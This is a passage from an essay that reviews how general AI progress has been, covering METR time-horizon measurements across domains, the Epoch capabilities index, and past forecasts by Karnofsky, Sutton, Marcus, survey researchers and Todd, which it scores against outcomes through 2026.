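C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 73%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method and found that capability on this scale rose roughly linearly over time, even though the calculation uses no dates.

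The index is useful for comparing models from different years, but it assumes much of what a test of generality should check. It gives each model one number, so a model that is very good at maths and poor with pictures appears as a middling model with large errors around its curve. Vision is also a small part of the index. Some components involve pictures, but none measures colourisation, lip reading or style transfer, and a specialist such as DDColor can't take the index's tests. The factor studies also cover language models, so they provide little evidence on whether progress in chatbots predicts progress in colourisation.

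### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares domains by human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For a horizon h and a task of length t, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

On METR's software tasks, β was about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon should therefore complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

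METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving data. Horizons for software, science questions and contest maths were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The self-driving horizon grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

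Poor vision only partly explains the gap in computer use. On OSWorld, a benchmark that supplies screenshots, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where models can read a page's structure as text.

The computer-use estimates are also rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it used the value of β from software. The method did not work for questions about video, because Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 82% on videos under two minutes to 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, too small a drop to give a meaningful horizon. METR also warned that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look more universal than it is.

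### Time horizons in 2026

For software, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks, and its estimate of the long-run doubling time remained 196 days. The best models later exceeded the range the tests could measure reliably, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

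METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

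*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also makes it harder to transfer a trend between domains. Fithian reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for computer use, a short horizon there could lengthen quickly without much improvement in the model.

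*Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without written reasoning. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days depending on the kind of task, although several kinds had too few benchmarks for a firm comparison.

### Hard exams and easy pictures

The time a task takes people is a particularly poor guide to its difficulty for AI when the task depends on seeing. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld, groups computer tasks by how long people would need. AI agents had difficulty with 76% of the tasks that would take a person over two hours, but also with 44% of those that would take under half an hour, largely because they had to read the screen and interact with it. Software tasks that short had long been the easy ones for AI.

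Models that do well on exams can still do poorly on simple puzzles. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, compares people and models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two puzzle tests. In ARC-AGI, the test-taker must find the rule behind changes in a coloured grid, and in VPCT, predict where a ball in a drawing will land. Most people score near-perfectly on the puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the post uses four.

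That comparison includes older models and doesn't show that the strongest models of late 2026 still fail such puzzles. But strong general models still miscounted by several objects per picture on average in the September 2026 tests by Di and colleagues.

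## Forecasts made from the breadth of deep learning, and how they turned out

Years before anyone measured time horizons or looked for a common factor in benchmark scores, people forecast that deep learning would probably succeed at many more tasks because it had already succeeded at many unrelated ones. Enough time has passed to compare some of these forecasts, and those of the sceptics, with what happened.

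### The argument from breadth

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning is a fairly simple method that isn't designed for any one task.
2. Within a few years it succeeded at many tasks that had little in common, and engineers redesigned little for each one.
3. A method that succeeds at many unrelated tasks probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to those tasks.
4. Deep learning will therefore probably succeed at many tasks that nobody has tried it on.

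The second premise is only partly true. LipNet's design got nine out of ten words wrong on YouTube clips, so engineers had to redesign it even for another lip-reading dataset.

Karnofsky (2016), of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, set out an early version of the argument in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguished the things people do with their minds, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms a machine would need to do them. If each activity needs its own algorithm, AI will advance through many specialised discoveries, but if a few algorithms cover most activities, one discovery could bring progress almost everywhere. Karnofsky considered the question open but thought recent progress had added evidence for the second possibility.

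On ImageNet, the best system's error rate with five guesses per image had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Researchers had also begun using deep learning to play Atari games, caption pictures and translate phrases. These newer systems seldom matched people, but Karnofsky took them as a sign that the method might apply to many problems.

Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought this might take only one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning. Besides the breadth of deep learning, he cited a list of the main unsolved problems in AI that six early-career researchers were compiling. None of the problems clearly required a decade or more of trial and error. He warned that his three main advisers, who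 were among the six, were friends of his and not a representative sample of the field.

His deadline is 2036, so nobody can score the forecast yet, and one outcome will be little evidence of whether 10% was the right probability. If transformative AI arrives in time, the result will favour a forecast of 10% over one of 1% by ten to one. If it doesn't, the 1% forecast will be favoured by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one.

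His guess about breakthroughs is also hard to score. The transformer and large-scale self-supervision both spread across most of AI after 2016, and they could count as two of the one to three breakthroughs. But if "deep learning" includes every later invention that uses a neural network, almost any success counts as a success for the same method, which makes the argument's conclusion very hard to refute.

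### Sutton's case for simple methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a reason why general methods might keep outperforming those built on human knowledge of a task. The cost of computing falls exponentially but hardly changes during one research project, so the quickest way to improve a program in that time is to build in such knowledge. Over decades, computing becomes so cheap that methods able to use much more of it overtake the knowledge-based ones. If the cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 2.8 times as much computing after three years and about 1,000 times as much after 20.

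Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In the 1970s, speech researchers built programs around knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Hidden Markov models, which relied more on statistics, beat those programs, and deep learning later beat hidden Markov models. Language processing followed the same pattern. An excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes how language models start training without anything like a dictionary yet learn to represent the meanings of words. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, observed in a 2018 lecture that systems worked better when people put no linguistic knowledge into them.

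The case studies mostly fit Sutton's account. The 313 colour bins and the reweighting of rare colours helped in 2016, but by 2021 Palette did better without them. Google's lip-reading system learned from far more video than earlier systems and used no specialised processing of the mouth.

But Sutton's argument supports only the first level of generality, where the same recipe works across tasks. The programs that won at chess and Go could not play each other's games. The argument also gives little help in predicting dates, because by Sutton's account the pattern took 20 years longer to appear in Go than in chess. And his four examples are all cases where the general method won.

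### What happens when only the successes are visible

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a method is general. A general method would succeed at 90% of tasks and a narrow one at 30%, so each success triples the odds. After three successes, the odds are 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.

This is correct if the forecaster picked the three tasks before anyone knew the results. Suppose instead that researchers tried 20 tasks and the forecaster heard about three that worked. All the forecaster has learned is that at least three of the 20 attempts succeeded. A general method would almost certainly manage that. A narrow method would have fewer than three successes with probability

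0.7²⁰ + 20 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁹ + 190 × 0.3² × 0.7¹⁸ ≈ 0.035

so it would have three or more 96% of the time. The evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.04, and the probability that the method is general rises from 20% to 21%.

The remedy is to count the failures too. Each failure divides the odds that the method is general by seven, because a narrow method fails 70% of the time and a general one fails 10%. If the forecaster knew all 20 results, 13 successes would nearly double those odds, but 12 successes would cut them to less than a tenth of what they were.

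The 87% figure also depends on the three successes being independent. Colourisation and style transfer both work on pictures and drew on networks trained to recognise objects. If they count as one success, the probability falls to 69% even without any selection.

Karnofsky said that his advisers chose his examples for how impressive, significant or surprising AI researchers found them, and left out self-driving cars and IBM's quiz-show program Watson because researchers found them less so. The list is a good record of what deep learning could do, but it contains no failures. Colourisation, lip reading and style transfer are also well known because they were impressive successes. This selection is a weaker objection in 2026 because there are so many successes, but the best answer to it is still a list of tasks written before the results were known.

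### The 2016 survey as a fixed list

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016. A random group of them estimated when each of 32 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The questions grew out of interviews with AI researchers, so the tasks aren't a random sample of human activities, but nobody could have selected them based on AI's later success.

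Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table shows 11 of them, with years calculated from the survey's median estimates.

| Task | Median forecast | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No |
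| Beating the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | No |
| Writing Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Yes |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2024 | No |
| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2026 | No |
| Showing a filmed scene from a new direction | 2028 | Yes |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | No |
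| Posing and proving publishable theorems | 2059 | No |

Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks (31%), with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about nine. It would be unfair to compare the 31% with the similar success rate of the narrow method in the example above, because the calculation treats a failure as final and many of these tasks weren't due for years.

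Levermore measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if AI has achieved the task and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the experts scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, so the experts seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would achieve first.

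That evidence is weak. Levermore shuffled the forecasts only once, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.31 × 0.69, which is also 0.21. Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, and Levermore rounded many of the experts' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse. Still, the experts were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones.

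Some of the verdicts are debatable. Levermore marked beating professional testers at every Atari game as not achieved, but *Atari early*, a forum post, had argued that this was probably feasible well before its median date of 2026. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had similar difficulty scoring his own early forecasts. He had given a 60% chance to progress on StarCraft through deep learning and marked this forecast as wrong, but noted that it was right on another reading of his wording.

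### Tasks that lagged

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts predicted at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. The experts had expected a robot to fold laundry 28 years before a program matched the best Putnam contestants. As of early 2023, robots could not fold laundry or assemble LEGO to the required standard. Robots have improved in the nearly four years since, so these findings are poor evidence of what the best robots can do today.

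By METR's estimates, AI has also improved much more slowly at self-driving than at software and maths. One likely reason is that data from the physical world is scarce, whereas huge amounts of text and code were already online.

Some tasks that don't require a body have also lagged. Lip reading from silent video is still far less accurate than speech recognition, and in September 2026 strong general models still miscounted objects in pictures. The successes of 2016 gave little reason to expect that a machine would prove new theorems before it could reliably count the objects in a photograph.

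### Marcus and the limits of perception

Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning's successes had less in common with reasoning than they seemed to. In his view, the method excels at sorting inputs into a limited number of categories when there is plenty of data and the test data resemble the training data. Speech and object recognition meet these conditions, but many problems in language, planning and science don't, so success at many perceptual tasks would be weak evidence that deep learning could solve them.

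He illustrated the problem with an experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied many unfamiliar even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for example, a network answered 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the network had never needed to output a 1 in the last place and had fitted all its training examples without learning to copy.

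Marcus found the same weakness in larger systems. DeepMind's Atari program used the same training settings for many games, but a successor to it failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle slightly. In another test, adding an irrelevant sentence to reading passages cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75% to 36%.

Using the same recipe to train a separate network for each game is little evidence that learning one game helps with another, and Marcus explicitly excluded such systems from his proposed test of general game playing. Gato's results on Boxing four years later supported him, since pretraining on other games didn't help.

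Marcus's stronger claim was that deep learning would need help from other techniques, especially symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules to variables as algebra does. His example was a "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears this can use the word immediately, but Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Prompting now provides one, at least for text, but his objection held longer for pictures. Veo 3 failed in 2025 to use a new colour scale, and most of the models in VIBE ignored the colour code in their example.

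Marcus also proposed four challenges that would take AI beyond classification:

- **Answering open-ended questions about any video or text.** Language models do this well for text. Video has been harder, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, was less accurate on longer videos.
- **Answering school science questions that require inference.** AI has gone far beyond this, to graduate-level questions.
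- **Learning one game in a way that helps with a very different one.** Gato is evidence against this kind of transfer, but it dates from 2022 and was small.
- **Building tents or IKEA shelves from instructions.** The LEGO task is the closest match in the 2016 survey, and AI had not achieved it by early 2023.

Marcus's descriptions of deep learning in 2018 were mostly accurate, and nine of his ten headings include the words "thus far". His suggestion that the field might be approaching a wall was much less accurate.

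### Mathematics as a test of the sceptics

Mathematics is a particularly good test of whether deep learning can go beyond perception. A proof is a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong step can ruin the result, and an unsolved problem has no published solution to imitate.

Forecasters expected slow progress. In a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction), the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached that level in July 2025.

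In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict this, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

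These results refute the claim that deep learning can't reach reasoning. Marcus could still describe the systems as hybrids if they write programs or use proof checkers, since both work with symbols. This would defend his call for hybrid systems but make it a much weaker objection to deep learning, because a network that learns to use a symbolic tool is still a trained network.

A better defence is that mathematics is unusual. A program can check a formal proof, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems without anyone marking its work, much as a colouriser can practise on any colour photograph. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such an easy and reliable check. For example, there is none for designing a useful evaluation, a task at which METR's staff found models weak.

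The mathematical results also don't complete the survey's last task, which was for AI to routinely come up with theorems and prove them. Solving hundreds of problems that people had already posed achieves most of that task, about 33 years ahead of the median forecast.

### The missing breakthroughs of 2018

*Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay from late 2018, put the chance that AI would match people at every intellectual task within ten years at no more than 1–2%. The essay argued that if such an advance were close, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time, but that there had been nothing comparable since March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a champion at Go. Its example of a missing breakthrough was a system that could play many games well after training on only one.

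How much the lack of breakthroughs in the 2.7 years after AlphaGo should count as evidence depends on how often we would expect them. Suppose they come at random, on average once a year if human-level AI is near and once every four years if it is far off. The chance of a 2.7-year gap would be e^−2.7, or 7%, in the first case and 51% in the second, so the gap would favour the sceptic by about seven to one. If breakthroughs came only every two years with human-level AI near, the chance of the same gap would be 26%, and the evidence would favour the sceptic by only two to one.

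The gap didn't last. GPT-3 made prompting famous in 2020, and prompting was more general than the transfer the author had asked for, though it worked in language rather than games. Transfer between games was still weak in Gato in 2022, so the author's particular example held up for several years, but it was a mistake to predict the next decade from a short pause.

A reader named Matthew replied to the essay with testable predictions. He expected AI to pass many of the most impressive benchmarks within a decade, including high-school mathematics and news writing that readers couldn't reliably tell from a journalist's. He also expected AI to control a robotic hand at least as well as a small animal could. The mathematics prediction came true years before the decade was up.

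Another commenter, Brian, pointed out that these predictions missed the main disagreement. He thought the hardest part would be coordinating many separate skills, as a company executive does, and didn't necessarily doubt that AI would pass the individual benchmarks. His objection has held up better than the essay's. Someone could accept every success in this history and still doubt that a system that does each part of a job well could do the whole job.

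### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were among the more optimistic, but several were still far too low.

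| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

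Todd attributes part of his error to how he extrapolated benchmark scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but it is much closer to how scores on hard benchmarks have risen from a low start. In early 2025, Todd also wasn't sure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

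The tournament results are similar. For four benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for its 2024 cost was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

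Both records mainly cover language models during a period when those models improved unusually fast. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI on maths and code, but they contain little about robots, lip reading or other tasks where progress may have been slower. They also don't show whose views about the distant future to trust, because accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks.

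### Whether, when and how reliably

The argument from breadth concerns whether deep learning will eventually master a task, and on that question it has done well. In 2016 neural networks could not write code, essays or mathematical proofs, and the sceptics who expected reasoning to stay out of reach were wrong. But a forecast without a date is easy to get right, since AI may still master any task it hasn't yet. Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by his deadline, and had to mark the forecast false because systems still struggled with noise, accents and overlapping speakers. By 2023, Levermore judged that AI could transcribe accented speech in noise as well as people.

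Forecasts of timing have been much less accurate, and the experts' dates were inconsistent from the start. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Other researchers, asked when machines could take over every occupation, gave 122 years, although the two questions are logically nearly the same. Wording also affected forecasts for individual tasks. The median researcher gave AI an even chance of producing a top-40 song within ten years, but researchers asked for the probability of this happening within ten years put it at 27.5%.

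Some forecast dates barely moved as AI improved. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would produce a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's new work was 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, put the chance of a similar achievement by 2028 at 50% or more. Simple extrapolation can do as well as this kind of judgement. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that continued the current trend. However, this method can't be applied to a task on which AI has no record yet.

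Reliability and affordable prices come later still. The survey's definition of "feasible" included neither everyday use nor price, so even a correct date would not have shown when a shop could buy a laundry-folding robot. The delay can last years, as in colourisation, where networks fooled judges about a third of the time in 2016 but Palette did not come close to the ideal 50% until 2021.

METR's curve for software tasks, with its β of 0.6, allows a rough estimate of the gap. A model that completes 15-hour tasks half the time should complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would reach 98% only on tasks of about ten minutes. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the model's successors would take about three and a half years to reach 98% on the 15-hour tasks. Few measurements support the curve at such high success rates, so the true delay could be quite different.

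AI's economic effects depend on its reliability and cost as well as its ability. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Most of them, including Todd, had also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and as of October 2026 there had been none.
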